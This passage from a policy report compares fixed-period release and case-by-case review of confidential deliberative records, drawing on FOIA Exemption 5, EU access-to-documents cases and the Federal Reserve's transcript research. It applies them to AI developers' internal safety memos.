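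The point about unfairness is stronger when a new rule covers old records. Pfeiffer wrote in 1984, when the privilege had no time limit, but the 2016 Act still applied to his draft. This probably did him little harm, since he had died in 1997 and had himself used the Freedom of Information Act to get Volume IV released. But an AI researcher who wrote a blunt memo in 2025 on the understanding that it would stay inside the company could reasonably object if a 2028 law opened it. Lawmakers could avoid this by covering only records written after the law takes effect, but a ten-year rule that began in 2028 would then open nothing until 2038.

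### Advice to presidents

American presidents get a shorter period than agencies do. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, a president can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office. If Trump leaves office in January 2029, a memo that a White House adviser wrote to him in November 2026 would lose this protection in January 2041. A memo that an agency official wrote the same day could keep the deliberative process privilege for almost eleven years longer. *The “Most Abused” Freedom of Information Act Exemption*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, suggests cutting the agencies' limit to 12 years.

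Because the 12-year period starts at the end of a presidency, earlier advice stays protected for longer. If a president serves eight years, advice written on the first day is protected for 20 years and advice written on the last day for 12. The benefit is that a whole administration's records become available together, and nobody has to work out a separate date for each document. However, a former president can still object after the 12 years are over because, as Kavanaugh noted, the Act does not affect any privilege based on the Constitution.

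On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the whole Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates" (The Spokesman-Review, *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional*). Within days White House lawyers had loosened the rules on preserving messages. In May a federal judge, John Bates, ordered most White House offices to comply with the Act, but his order did not cover Trump or the vice president (IBTimes UK, *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?*). The government appealed, and on October 16 the appeals judges questioned its lawyer sharply, according to Foretek (2026), *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

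KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports that the government argues, among other things, that the Act could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president. Twenty-five former national security officials told the appeals court that in their experience it does not. American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) summarises their brief, though the group is one of those suing the government. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that a release date set by law can become doubtful even after the law has stood for almost 50 years, and that staff may stop keeping the records while the case is pending.

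### Periods elsewhere

Other institutions use periods ranging from no delay to 30 years. The table describes each rule as adopted in the year shown. Legislation sets the American, EU and British periods for government records. The New Zealand Cabinet and, for the most part, the central banks set their own periods and can change them more easily.

| Records | Period | Counted from | Opens without a request? | Main exceptions | Adopted |
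|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' deliberations | 25 years | Creation of the record, up to the date of the request | No | All other exemptions and privileges | 2016 |
| Advice to US presidents | Up to 12 years | End of the presidency | Usually no | Classified material, privacy, constitutional privilege | 1978; disputed in court in 2026 |
| EU institutions' documents | Up to 30 years | Creation | Partly, through the historical archives | Privacy, commercial interests, sensitive documents | 2001 |
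| UK public records | 20 years, formerly 30 | Creation | Yes, if selected for the National Archives | Departments can keep or close records with approval | 2010, phased in from 2013 |
| US Federal Reserve, minutes | 3 weeks | Policy meeting | Yes | Minutes summarise the discussion | 2004 |
| US Federal Reserve, transcripts | About 5 years | Policy meeting | Yes | Some confidential passages | 1993 |
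| European Central Bank, accounts of meetings | 4 weeks | Policy meeting | Yes | Accounts do not name speakers | 2015 |
| European Central Bank, full minutes | 30 years | Policy meeting | No | Confidential material | 2004 |
| Bank of England, minutes | None | Published with the decision | Yes | Minutes summarise the discussion | 2015 |
| Bank of England, transcripts | 8 years | Policy meeting | Yes | Some confidential passages | 2015 |
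| New Zealand Cabinet papers | 30 business days | Final Cabinet decision | Yes | Ministers can withhold material for good reason | 2019 |

The central banks publish records of the same meeting at two different times. Within weeks, the Federal Reserve publishes minutes describing what its committee discussed, but it doesn't reveal who said what for about five years. An AI developer could do the same by publishing a summary of the safety group's disagreement soon after a release and the researchers' own memo years later. However, this would work only if the summary mentioned the disagreement, and someone at the company would choose how to describe it.

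New Zealand has a much shorter period than most governments. A minister takes a paper to Cabinet setting out a problem, the options and a recommendation, and the government publishes it within 30 business days of Cabinet's final decision unless there is a good reason to withhold it. Under this rule, the invented company would publish the advisory group's recommendation within about six weeks of the chief executive rejecting it. But a Cabinet paper is a finished document that a minister has approved, and the government does not publish officials' earlier drafts and emails with it. The example therefore supports quick publication of the group's recommendation more than quick publication of the researchers' memo.

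### Release after an event

Some records open after a particular event rather than after a set time. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, keeps a public file on each major crash. The file contains factual reports, interviews and photographs, and the board normally opens it once investigators have finished gathering facts, often months before the board decides the probable cause. By law, the board must publish the relevant parts of the cockpit voice transcript at its first public hearing on the crash or, if it holds no hearing, when most of the other factual reports go into the file. The recording itself and the investigators' draft analysis stay closed.

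Tying release to an event suits work of unpredictable length. A simple investigation may take months and a difficult one two years, so any fixed period would open some files too early and others too late. For AI records, the event might be the repair of a security flaw, the end of an incident investigation or the withdrawal of a model. If the researchers' memo described a flaw that engineers fixed in a week, an event-based rule could allow that passage to be released within days of the repair, whereas a ten-year rule would keep it confidential until 2037.

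However, whoever wants to keep the record closed may control the event that opens it. A company could leave its incident investigation formally open for years, or never withdraw a model it uses only internally. The obvious remedy is to open the record on the event or after a set number of years, whichever comes first. The air accident files are also mostly factual, so they are little help in deciding when to release the arguments.

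### What a fixed period does well

Anyone who knows a record's date can work out when it should open and object if it doesn't. In May 2017 the Department of Transportation issued regulations that stated the 25-year limit backwards, so that the privilege applied *only* to records at least 25 years old. Blutstein reports in *FOIA News* that the department corrected the mistake after learning of it, and that the correction was due to be published on June 5. A mistake in applying a harm test would have been harder to spot, because reasonable people disagree about harm.

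A fixed date also leaves officials less room to be inconsistent or self-interested. The Department of Homeland Security released many of the same records on an immigration detention centre in California to the broadcaster NPR and to POGO. In POGO's copies, it used Exemption 5 to black out long passages that it had given to NPR in full, including some that criticised the centre's mental health care. POGO found the redactions largely arbitrary. Under a fixed period, no official could have used the privilege to black out those passages after the date had passed.

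Automatic release helps people who do not know what to ask for. The Archive could request Volume V because everyone knew the history had five volumes, but an outsider has no similar way to know that a private company's memo exists. If AI companies had to release records only on request, a time limit would be nearly useless unless they also had to publish a list of their closed records. Even with automatic release, people need a decent catalogue to find the records. The CIA released Volume III in 1998 under a law on the Kennedy assassination, but it stayed in an archive box marked "CIA miscellaneous" until Barrett came across it in 2005.

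### Where fixed periods fail

A single fixed period suits some records badly. The same 25-year limit covers a historian's unflattering draft about events two decades old and an official's advice on a negotiation still under way. A safety team's files are just as mixed, since one folder might hold a complaint about a rushed test, a position for negotiating with a regulator and a colleague's criticism of a named employee.

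Exceptions can deal with this, but they can also grow to cover most of the records. If the rule exempted legal advice, a nervous manager might copy a lawyer into every safety discussion and claim it was all legal advice. If it exempted security information without saying who decides what counts, the company could apply the label to almost any memo about an AI model's dangerous capabilities. Kaplan hoped that papers opened under the 2016 limit would help explain why President George W. Bush decided to invade Iraq, but the limit does not open classified papers, and many of the relevant ones are probably classified.

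Opening the records also takes work. Federal agencies normally have 20 working days to decide on a request, yet the Justice Department told the group seeking the memo on the Qatari jet that it would need 620 days. Britain phased in its cut from 30 years to 20 over a decade, with departments transferring two years' worth of records each year, because moving ten years' worth at once would have overwhelmed them. An AI developer might have to check hundreds of thousands of chat messages for dangerous details before a release date. If it started late, it would probably either miss the date or redact far more than it needed to.

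The public-sector periods are also based on the assumption that institutions and policies last a long time. Twelve years is three presidential terms, but AI developers replace their models much faster. OpenAI was assessing Astra in August 2026, and by the end of September it had decided against releasing a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. If a 12-year period ran from the August assessment, the arguments about Astra would stay confidential until August 2038. They might still interest historians, or a court if someone had kept them, but they would be far too late to help anyone decide whether to use Astra.

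## How case-by-case review works and where it fails

The outcome of case-by-case review depends on who reads a record, what harm they expect from its release, and whether anyone can overrule them. Outsiders cannot request a private developer's memos, so the evidence on how review works comes from public authorities.

### One request from start to finish

In 2007 an FBI agent pretended to work for the Associated Press to get a teenager who had sent bomb threats to his school to click on a link that installed software revealing his location. The public learned of the trick in October 2014, and within days the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for its records on the practice. Judge Patricia Millett's 2021 opinion in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* traces what happened to the request over almost seven years.

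Agency staff have to search for records before anyone considers whether releasing them would cause harm, and staff who overlook an embarrassing email risk little more than an order to search again. In one case, the FBI first replied to a records request by saying it had found nothing. After the Reporters Committee and the Associated Press sued, it found 267 pages. In 2017 the appeals court ruled that the FBI still had not searched properly, because it had skipped the director's office. The FBI then released another 328 pages in whole or in part.

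Requesters can also miss records by choosing the wrong search terms. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), a lawsuit over AI policy records, mentions that the group had limited part of its request to documents containing certain combinations of terms, such as "AI" with "Defense Production Act". That part of the request would have missed a memo that raised concerns but referred only to "the model".

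Information officers at the agency then read the records found in the search, decide which exemptions apply, and release whatever they can separate from the protected parts. They work for the people whose emails they are reviewing. Their superiors will probably hear at once if they release a damaging page, while the worst likely outcome of withholding too much is a court defeat years later.

European officials would also have to consider whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm, which Exemption 5 does not require of American officials. POGO quotes a lawyer, Anne Weismann, who wants Congress to require this, since judges already do it when the government claims the same privilege in other lawsuits.

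A requester who is refused can appeal, but the appeal is heard within the same agency. The courts are independent but slow. In the FBI case, the district judge upheld every disputed refusal. The appeals court overturned some of them on July 2, 2021, fourteen years after the agent's trick.

### What an American agency has to show

An agency that invokes the deliberative process privilege must first show that a record is both predecisional and deliberative. A predecisional record dates from before the agency settled its position, and a deliberative one was part of the discussion that helped the agency reach it. The FBI could not show this for its draft slides, which explained a policy already in force. Nor could it show this for a form where it had listed factual errors in someone else's draft report, because the form left no room for opinion.

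The Supreme Court had considered drafts four months earlier, in *Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club*. Two wildlife agencies had drafted opinions that a rule proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency would probably endanger protected species. They never adopted the drafts. The EPA changed the rule, and the wildlife agencies approved the new version. The Sierra Club argued that the drafts were in effect final because they were the agencies' last word on the original proposal. The court disagreed. In a passage that Millett quotes, it said that finality depends on whether a document states a position the agency has settled on, not on whether it is "last in line". An agency still cannot keep a settled decision confidential by labelling it a draft.

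The ruling could matter a good deal for AI. Suppose officials at a federal testing institute draft a finding that a model's safeguards are too weak, the developer strengthens them in response, and the institute's final report is favourable. The draft would probably remain privileged, although it is the best record of the model's original safeguards.

Since 2016 the agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure. Millett explained that the agency must say how releasing this particular kind of material *would*, not just *could*, impair its future deliberations. It may group similar records together, but it has to explain the harm for each group, and fear of embarrassment does not count as harm.

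The FBI said that staff would be less candid if they expected publication. Millett found this too general and pointed out that the same official had used nearly the same words in a 2008 case, eight years before the requirement existed. The court also ruled that the Justice Department could not withhold drafts of its inspector general's report on the FBI's trick. The drafts were privileged, but the department had not shown that releasing them would cause any specific harm. By contrast, in a 2020 case the same court had accepted a detailed explanation, several pages long, for redactions to four pages of records.

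However, an agency can sometimes meet this requirement with little explanation. The court let the FBI withhold emails in which its director, James Comey, and senior colleagues discussed how to defend the practice in a letter to the *New York Times*. The FBI's written explanation was equally thin, but the court thought the harm was obvious from the context, since officials were discussing undercover tactics during a public controversy. Officials arguing about a dangerous AI model while Congress demanded answers could make much the same case for withholding their records, which are the ones outsiders would most want to read.

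### How often agencies use Exemption 5

Federal agencies cited Exemption 5 a total of 81,752 times in the 2013 fiscal year and 61,135 times in 2018, according to POGO. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press put the 2019 figure at more than 74,000. These counts include uses of the exemption for privileges other than the deliberative process privilege.

The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) reports that Exemption 5 made up 6.03% of all exemptions that agencies cited in fiscal year 2025. Two privacy exemptions and one for law-enforcement techniques made up almost 85%. The 6.03% share probably understates how much Exemption 5 matters for policy records, because the Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests, many from people who wanted their own immigration files, which contain a lot of personal data and little policy advice.

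Agencies rarely withhold all the records someone requests. Of the 824,767 requests they decided on the merits in 2025, they released all the records in 18.9%, some of the material in 74.8% and none in 6.3%. But a partial release can withhold anything from a single name to almost the entire document.

Outsiders can rarely see what a redaction hides, but leaks sometimes reveal it. In December 2019 the Pentagon released redacted emails about a freeze on military aid to Ukraine. Weeks later the website Just Security obtained unredacted copies. POGO reports that the hidden words included "Clear direction from POTUS to continue to hold", meaning the order came from the president. An order from a superior usually has a weak claim to the deliberative process privilege, because it tends to report a decision already made.

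### The European test

In the European Union, Article 4(3) of Regulation 1049/2001 protects deliberation in two stages. Before an institution decides a matter, it must refuse access to related documents that it received or wrote for internal use if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making. After the decision, the same test applies only to opinions that officials wrote for internal use during deliberations and preliminary consultations. In both stages, the institution must release the document anyway if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

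Suppose a developer sends a letter asking for leniency to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Once the office has decided, Article 4(3) no longer protects the letter, though the exception for commercial interests might. Article 4(3) can still protect an official's memo about the letter for up to 30 years if releasing the memo would still do serious harm.

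Institutions sometimes drop a claim that disclosure would cause serious harm. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s implicit refusal to give public access* concerns an academic who asked in November 2024 for emails about combating child sexual abuse online. In March 2025 the Commission released parts of 11 documents and withheld three completely, partly to protect its decision-making. A year later it released parts of all 14 and no longer gave that reason, although negotiations on the proposed law were continuing.

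The public-interest test also puts requesters in an awkward position, because they have to argue for releasing a document they haven't read. Under EU case law, as the European Commission describes it, they must identify a public interest that outweighs the reasons for refusal and show precisely how releasing the document would serve it.

An institution can skip case-by-case review by relying on a general presumption, which treats every document of a certain type as harmful to release, so that no one has to examine the document itself. EU courts have accepted such presumptions for the files of competition investigations, among others. These presumptions save work and protect companies that have to hand over secrets to an investigator.

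### The refusal to release X's risk assessment

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. They must send a report on each assessment to the European Commission and later publish it with confidential passages removed. The Commission refused a journalist's request for the first such report by X, formerly Twitter. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) and the Commission's reply to an earlier stage of the inquiry give the dates of the case.

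| Date | Event | Full months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2023 | The journalist requests the report, which X submitted twelve days earlier | 0 |
| November 8, 2023 | The Commission's digital department refuses, citing X's commercial interests | 1 |
| November 9, 2023 | The journalist asks the Commission to review the refusal | 1 |
| December 2023 | The Commission opens a formal investigation of X | 2 |
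| June 20, 2024 | The Commission refuses again, citing the investigation and a general presumption | 8 |
| September 19, 2024 | The journalist complains to the Ombudsman | 11 |
| November 15, 2024 | The Ombudsman gives her preliminary view that the refusal was maladministration | 13 |
| November 27, 2024 | X publishes a redacted version | 14 |
| November 3, 2025 | The Ombudsman recommends that the Commission assess the report individually | 25 |
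| February 19, 2026 | The Commission rejects the recommendation | 28 |
| May 7, 2026 | The Ombudsman closes the case and confirms her finding | 31 |

The Commission's first refusal cited only X's commercial interests. The review should have taken 15 working days, or 30 with an extension, but it took more than seven months. The delay gave the Commission another reason to refuse, because by the time it answered, it had opened an investigation of X.

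The European Commission argued that its investigations of platforms resemble competition cases, because it has similar powers to demand information and the law gives outsiders no access to the file. It also argued that releasing X's report early would have deprived X of its right to remove confidential passages before publication. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied that X could not have expected the whole report to stay secret, because the law required X to publish it regardless of any investigation. She added that the Commission could have asked X which passages were sensitive.

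The Commission also feared that if X did not answer such a question, officials would have to decide for themselves what was sensitive. X might then sue, and the Commission's dialogue with platforms might suffer. These risks are real, and they all give officials reasons to refuse. Anjinho answered that on this reasoning no institution could ever release a document by an outside author. She also doubted that platforms would become less cooperative, since the law obliges them to cooperate and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

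The two sides disagreed most sharply about the public interest. The Commission considered wanting to scrutinise X's compliance, or to understand the risks of using the platform, a private interest, and held that its own supervision served the public best. Anjinho pointed out that large platforms can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, which are not just private matters. The Commission's position would leave very little of the public-interest test, because if scrutiny of a company's risks does not count as a public interest, it is hard to see what a requester could argue.

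The Commission's argument about timing was fair in 2023, when it had just received the report. Its refusal to look at the redacted passages individually after X had published the rest is much harder to defend. But the Ombudsman can only make recommendations, so the Commission could reject her finding and leave X's redactions as they were.

The AI Office might make the same argument about AI developers. Its new rules for investigating general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, took effect on August 10, 2026. They cover access to the file and the protection of confidential information, the two features of platform investigations that the Commission relied on in X's case. According to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the Commission already extends presumptions by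 analogy to areas where the courts have not approved them. Anjinho's best argument would also be weaker for AI, because developers that follow the EU code of practice don't have to publish more than a summary of their model reports.

### Delay and cost

American agencies had 339,671 overdue requests at the end of fiscal year 2025, 27% more than a year earlier, according to the Department of Justice. Simple requests took 49 days on average. Agencies finished about three quarters of their complex requests within 100 days, but that figure excludes those still pending. The system cost $661 million, or roughly $400 for each request processed.

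The trend is probably worse than these figures suggest. Requests rose by almost 14% in a year. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that the number of full-time staff handling them at 25 departments and agencies fell by 16%. The backlog of appeals more than doubled, to 11,652.

The European Parliament civil liberties committee's *Report on public access to documents* (2026) states that the European Commission missed the legal deadline in 85% of "the reviewed cases". In 60%, the delay exceeded 60 working days. The report doesn't describe the sample, so these figures may not hold for all requests. The Good Lobby's *Complaints surge as report raises concerns over fast-track law-making* (2026) notes that the European Ombudsman handled nearly 3,500 complaints of all kinds in 2025, 54% more than in 2024.

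Requesters who challenge a refusal often get more access. When asked to reconsider, the Commission granted full or partial access in 51% of cases in 2022, 85% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. The committee took this as a sign that officials had not examined the initial requests thoroughly. That seems likely, although people with a strong case are also more likely to ask for a review. The Council of the EU refused to release three documents at the review stage, then decided in January 2026 to release all three in full after the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. Most requesters never ask for a review. In 2024 the Commission received 6,938 initial requests and 641 requests for review.

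### Requests for AI regulators' files

People have begun to ask AI regulators for their records, with mixed results. In December 2025 a researcher asked the European Commission's AI Office for documents on the drafting of its code of practice, including the names of the participating experts and their feedback. The correspondence is on AsktheEU, a website that publishes such requests. The Commission extended its deadline to January 29, 2026, missed it, and on February 10 asked him to narrow his request to 15 documents. He replied that no law set such a limit and that, by his count, the Commission held almost 1,000 feedback forms on the drafts alone. The Commission later sent him several batches of attachments.

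In an earlier case, an organisation asked the Commission's trade department in April 2023 for its documents on the proposed AI Act. The European Ombudsman records that the Commission decided only in August, after the organisation had complained, and then released three of 14 documents in full and most of the others in part.

In the United States, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked for messages containing words such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias" that staff of the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) had exchanged with members of its consortium. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the text of the federal review framework. Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that it had sent requests to four agencies and asked each to expedite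 its response.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which handles requests for the institute's records. In *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), DSIT partly answered questions about the invitees and budget of an institute event within a week. The requester complained that the reply was incomplete, and DSIT released more information nine days later in *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024). But DSIT (2025) refused to release ministers' exchanges with AI chatbots, arguing that a single request can be too burdensome to answer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which hears British appeals, found in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) that the department had missed the 20-working-day limit on another request.

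A British decision on a different department may be a better guide to how requests for safety evaluations would fare. Someone asked the Home Office for its evaluations of AI tools it had tested on asylum applications. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the refusal both because the evaluations related to the formulation of government policy and because they contained information provided in confidence. The AI Security Institute tests companies' models partly with information the companies give it, so it could probably refuse requests on the second ground too.

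Most of these requests concerned policy, procedure or outside contacts. Anyone who wanted officials' arguments about a particular model's safety would first have to know that the officials had examined it.

### What review does better than a fixed date

Case-by-case review can take account of what a record contains. The appeals court in the FBI case considered six groups of documents separately. It protected discussions of undercover tactics but not a list of factual corrections, though all concerned the same affair. A fixed period counted from each record's date would have treated a tactical email the same as a list of corrections from the same day.

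Case-by-case review can also open records while they are still useful. The academic who wanted the emails on child sexual abuse waited 16 months, which is far too long, but he received them while lawmakers were still negotiating. Under a 25-year rule, he would have had to wait until about 2049. In the invented case, a reviewer could release the researchers' complaint about weak safeguards in the month the company launched the model, and hold back only the paragraph on how to get around the safeguards.

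If that paragraph was still dangerous after ten years, the reviewer could keep it closed, and could do the same again after twenty.

### Why writers cannot predict the outcome

People who write a record cannot know how a later reviewer will judge it. Courts had long protected drafts, so the staff who drafted the inspector general's report on the FBI had good reason to expect confidentiality, and the district judge agreed. They lost that protection because a Justice Department official later wrote a poor explanation of the harm disclosure would cause. Comey's emails stayed closed despite an equally poor explanation. Neither result depended on anything within the writers' control when they wrote.

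Reviewers can also choose whichever label is convenient. According to ClientEarth's *Commission hid information of environmental impact on mining projects, EU watchdog finds* (2026), the Ombudsman found in July 2026 that the Commission had wrongly withheld documents on the environmental effects of mining projects. The Commission had called the information commercially sensitive, but the Ombudsman found its reasons unconvincing. ClientEarth had brought the complaint, so it is not a neutral source, but X's case involved the same label two years earlier. Almost any company document has some commercial value, so the label is easy to apply and hard for an outsider to dispute.

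### When a company reviews its own records

A private developer that promised to review its safety records for release would have the same incentives to refuse as a public agency, but would face almost none of the pressure to disclose. In the hypothetical case, the reviewer would probably be the company's top lawyer, who answers to the chief executive who rejected the advice. If the company's grounds for withholding were as open-ended as Anthropic's grounds for redaction, they could justify nearly any refusal. The researchers could object internally, but an outsider could not appeal unless a law or contract provided for someone to hear the appeal.

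Such an appeal body would need to read the records itself. In one case POGO describes, the Justice Department withheld part of a White House email as privileged. Judge James Boasberg read the full text in private and found neither a request for legal advice nor any deliberation in it. The group that requested the email could not have shown this, because it had seen only the opening words.

The body would also need the power to order release. The Ombudsman's office inspected X's full report and found against the Commission at every stage, yet the journalist still has only the version that X chose to publish. The body would need a rule for unanswered requests too. Under EU law, a requester can treat an institution's missed deadline as a refusal and go to court or to the Ombudsman. Without such a rule, nothing further would happen if an AI company did not reply to a request for the researchers'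 memo.

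## How expected publication changes what people say and write

Staff who write safety memos will know that outsiders may eventually read them, whether the company releases them on a fixed date or after review. Some may prepare more carefully, and others may keep their doubts to themselves. Economists have worked out when to expect each reaction and have tested their predictions on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The committee differs from an AI developer's safety team in important ways, but nearly verbatim records of its private discussions exist from both before and after its members learned that the public would read them.

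### Reputation and advice

Economists explain both reactions by career concerns, meaning that people care what others think of their ability because better jobs or respect may depend on it. In Bengt Holmström's standard model, people work harder when observers can judge their performance more accurately. A safety researcher who expects strangers to read her memo has more reason to check her figures. This tendency to prepare better when expecting publication is the discipline effect.

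The same researcher may also be afraid of looking foolish. If she disagrees with everyone else and is wrong, she takes the blame alone instead of sharing it with them. People tend to stay close to the accepted view when they expect publication, which is called the conformity effect.

According to the theory summarised in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), people who expect publication tend to conform if they are unsure of their own ability, but may exaggerate their disagreement to stand out if they are confident in it. Both reactions should be stronger early in a career, when observers know little about a person and one document can change their opinion.

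### Seeing the advice and seeing the result

What outsiders can see also matters. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between seeing what an expert did and seeing the result. Its example is abstract, but it fits a safety adviser who must call a new model either dangerous or safe.

Suppose that half of new models are dangerous, and that half of advisers are good and half bad. Nobody, including the adviser, knows which kind she is. A good adviser's tests always detect a dangerous model, but are no better than a coin toss on a safe one. A bad adviser's tests are a coin toss on every model. An adviser who reports what her tests show will be right five times in eight on average, compared with one in two if she always gives the same answer.

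Now suppose outsiders will read her advice and also learn the truth about the model. If they assume she reports her tests honestly, they will estimate the probability that she is a good adviser as follows.

| Her advice | Model proves dangerous | Model proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Safe" | 0 | 1/2 |

Calling a model safe can never make an adviser look better than calling it dangerous. It can also ruin her reputation if the model turns out to be dangerous, because a good adviser would have noticed. She therefore says "dangerous" whatever her tests show. Outsiders come to expect this, so they no longer learn anything from her advice about the model or about her.

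If outsiders learned only whether she had been right, she would have no reason to prefer one answer over the other. Being right would raise their estimate of her to 3/5 and being wrong would lower it, so she would report her tests honestly and be right five times in eight. This part of the example is artificial because outsiders rarely know that advice was right without knowing what it was. But the point about answers that sound clever applies more widely. In a company where able people are thought to recognise false alarms, the clever answer would be "safe", and publication would push advisers towards that instead.

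Publication does not always have this effect. If a good adviser's tests wrongly flagged no more than a quarter of safe models, Prat's condition for honest advice would hold even with publication. Publication would then be an improvement because it would help outsiders recognise good advisers.

Prat also found that outsiders can see more of the advice without causing conformity when they are more likely to learn the consequences. He concludes that nobody should reveal an action before its consequences are visible. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the authorities implement it. This is a good argument for delaying the release of safety memos, but delay does not always prevent conformity. In the example, the adviser hid what her tests showed even though outsiders did learn the truth about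 the model.

Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that letting outsiders see the consequences of decisions can make those decisions worse when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. An expert who wants to be proved right favours the more likely answer. If a model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, an adviser who called it safe would have a 95% chance of being proved right, but a sensible company would still want to hear about the risk.

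### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), made up of the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks, sets American interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over the tapes, but they also kept typed transcripts.

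Most members of the Federal Open Market Committee learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed in October 1993, when Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to release the old transcripts after five years. It formally decided to do the same for future meetings later, but Hansen and colleagues argue that from November 1993 members assumed the public would read their words.

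Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had warned Congress against this. He said members tested half-formed ideas on one another and often changed their minds, and could not do so if those ideas would soon be public. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The episode is useful to researchers because it came as a surprise. Members had spoken for years believing that no outsider would ever read a transcript, and the pressure to publish came from Congress. If the committee had chosen to publish transcripts because its debates were already becoming more formal, researchers could not have told whether publication caused the formality.

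### How Hansen and colleagues measured the change

Hansen and colleagues collected the transcripts of all 149 meetings that Greenspan chaired between August 1987 and January 2006, about 5.5 million words. To measure the effect of publication, they limited the sample to meetings from 1989 to 1997 and to the 19 members who were serving when the news broke.

They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members presented views they had spent weeks preparing, so better preparation should show there. In the policy discussion, Greenspan usually proposed a policy and the others responded. Conformity should show there, because members had a clear position to agree or disagree with.

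Some of their measures are counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. To measure content, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that sorts words into topics by which ones tend to appear together. They had it find 40 topics, such as inflation and trade, and estimate how much of each member's speech concerned each one. A researcher had already read the transcripts and recorded who disagreed with Greenspan, and they used this record to identify the topics that went with disagreement. This let them use a member's choice of topics to estimate how likely the member was to be dissenting.

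Hansen and colleagues compared members of the same committee who had worked at the Federal Reserve for different lengths of time, because simply comparing speech before and after 1993 could mislead. The economy changed over those years, and so did what members had to discuss. The Federal Reserve also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. A recession or a new editing policy would affect everyone in a meeting, but concern about reputation should affect newcomers more.

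Their equation accounts for differences between members and between meetings in, for example, how many questions are asked. It estimates how much an extra year of experience matters and whether that changed after October 1993. Relative to a colleague with one more year of experience, a member used an estimated 0.21 more numbers per meeting in the economic discussion after the change than before. For two members whose experience differs by 20 years, the shift is about four numbers per meeting, roughly half the earlier average of eight.

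The table gives the changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. "Newcomers" shows how much more a member changed than a colleague with 20 more years of experience.

| Measure | Economic discussion, all members | Economic discussion, newcomers | Policy discussion, all members | Policy discussion, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | No clear change | +30% | No clear change |
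| Statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change | +3.5% |

Members spoke for longer in the policy discussion but took fewer turns and asked fewer questions, which suggests they were reading prepared remarks. Newcomers changed the most. They also covered a narrower range of topics in the policy discussion, but in the economic discussion they raised topics that differed more from their colleagues'. Newcomers seem to have arrived better prepared and then become more cautious once Greenspan had spoken.

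Hansen and colleagues checked whether newcomers had already been changing before 1993 by repeating the analysis as if the news had broken in October 1990. They found almost no significant effects, which supports their reading. However, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by an estimated 48% after the imaginary event, about the same as after the real one. The estimate was too imprecise to count as a finding, and the researchers attributed it to noise, but it makes the use of numbers a weaker sign of discipline than the table suggests. Newcomers' talk about data topics is a stronger sign, because it rose after the real event but not after the imaginary one.

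### Did better preparation outweigh conformity?

Better preparation should make members' remarks more informative, and conformity should make them less so. To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence, reasoning that if a member says something informative, colleagues will take up the same topics later. A member scores highly if influential colleagues go on to discuss what that member discussed. The method resembles PageRank, Google's way of ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from important pages.

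They measured influence within a meeting, from the economic discussion to the policy discussion, and across meetings, from one policy discussion to the next. After 1993, newcomers' influence over the committee rose relative to that of experienced members, by 1.8% to 6.7% within meetings and 0.8% to 5.5% across them, depending on the measure of topic similarity. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan across meetings rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. The authors conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

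This measure is clever, but it shows only that colleagues took up the newcomers' topics, not that the newcomers were right about interest rates. The authors do not claim that monetary policy improved. In the comparison across meetings, conformity could also look like influence if newcomers began to raise the same topics as everyone else and the committee returned to those topics at the next meeting. This is less of a concern within meetings, because newcomers were becoming *less* like their colleagues in the economic discussion.

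### Why other studies reach different conclusions

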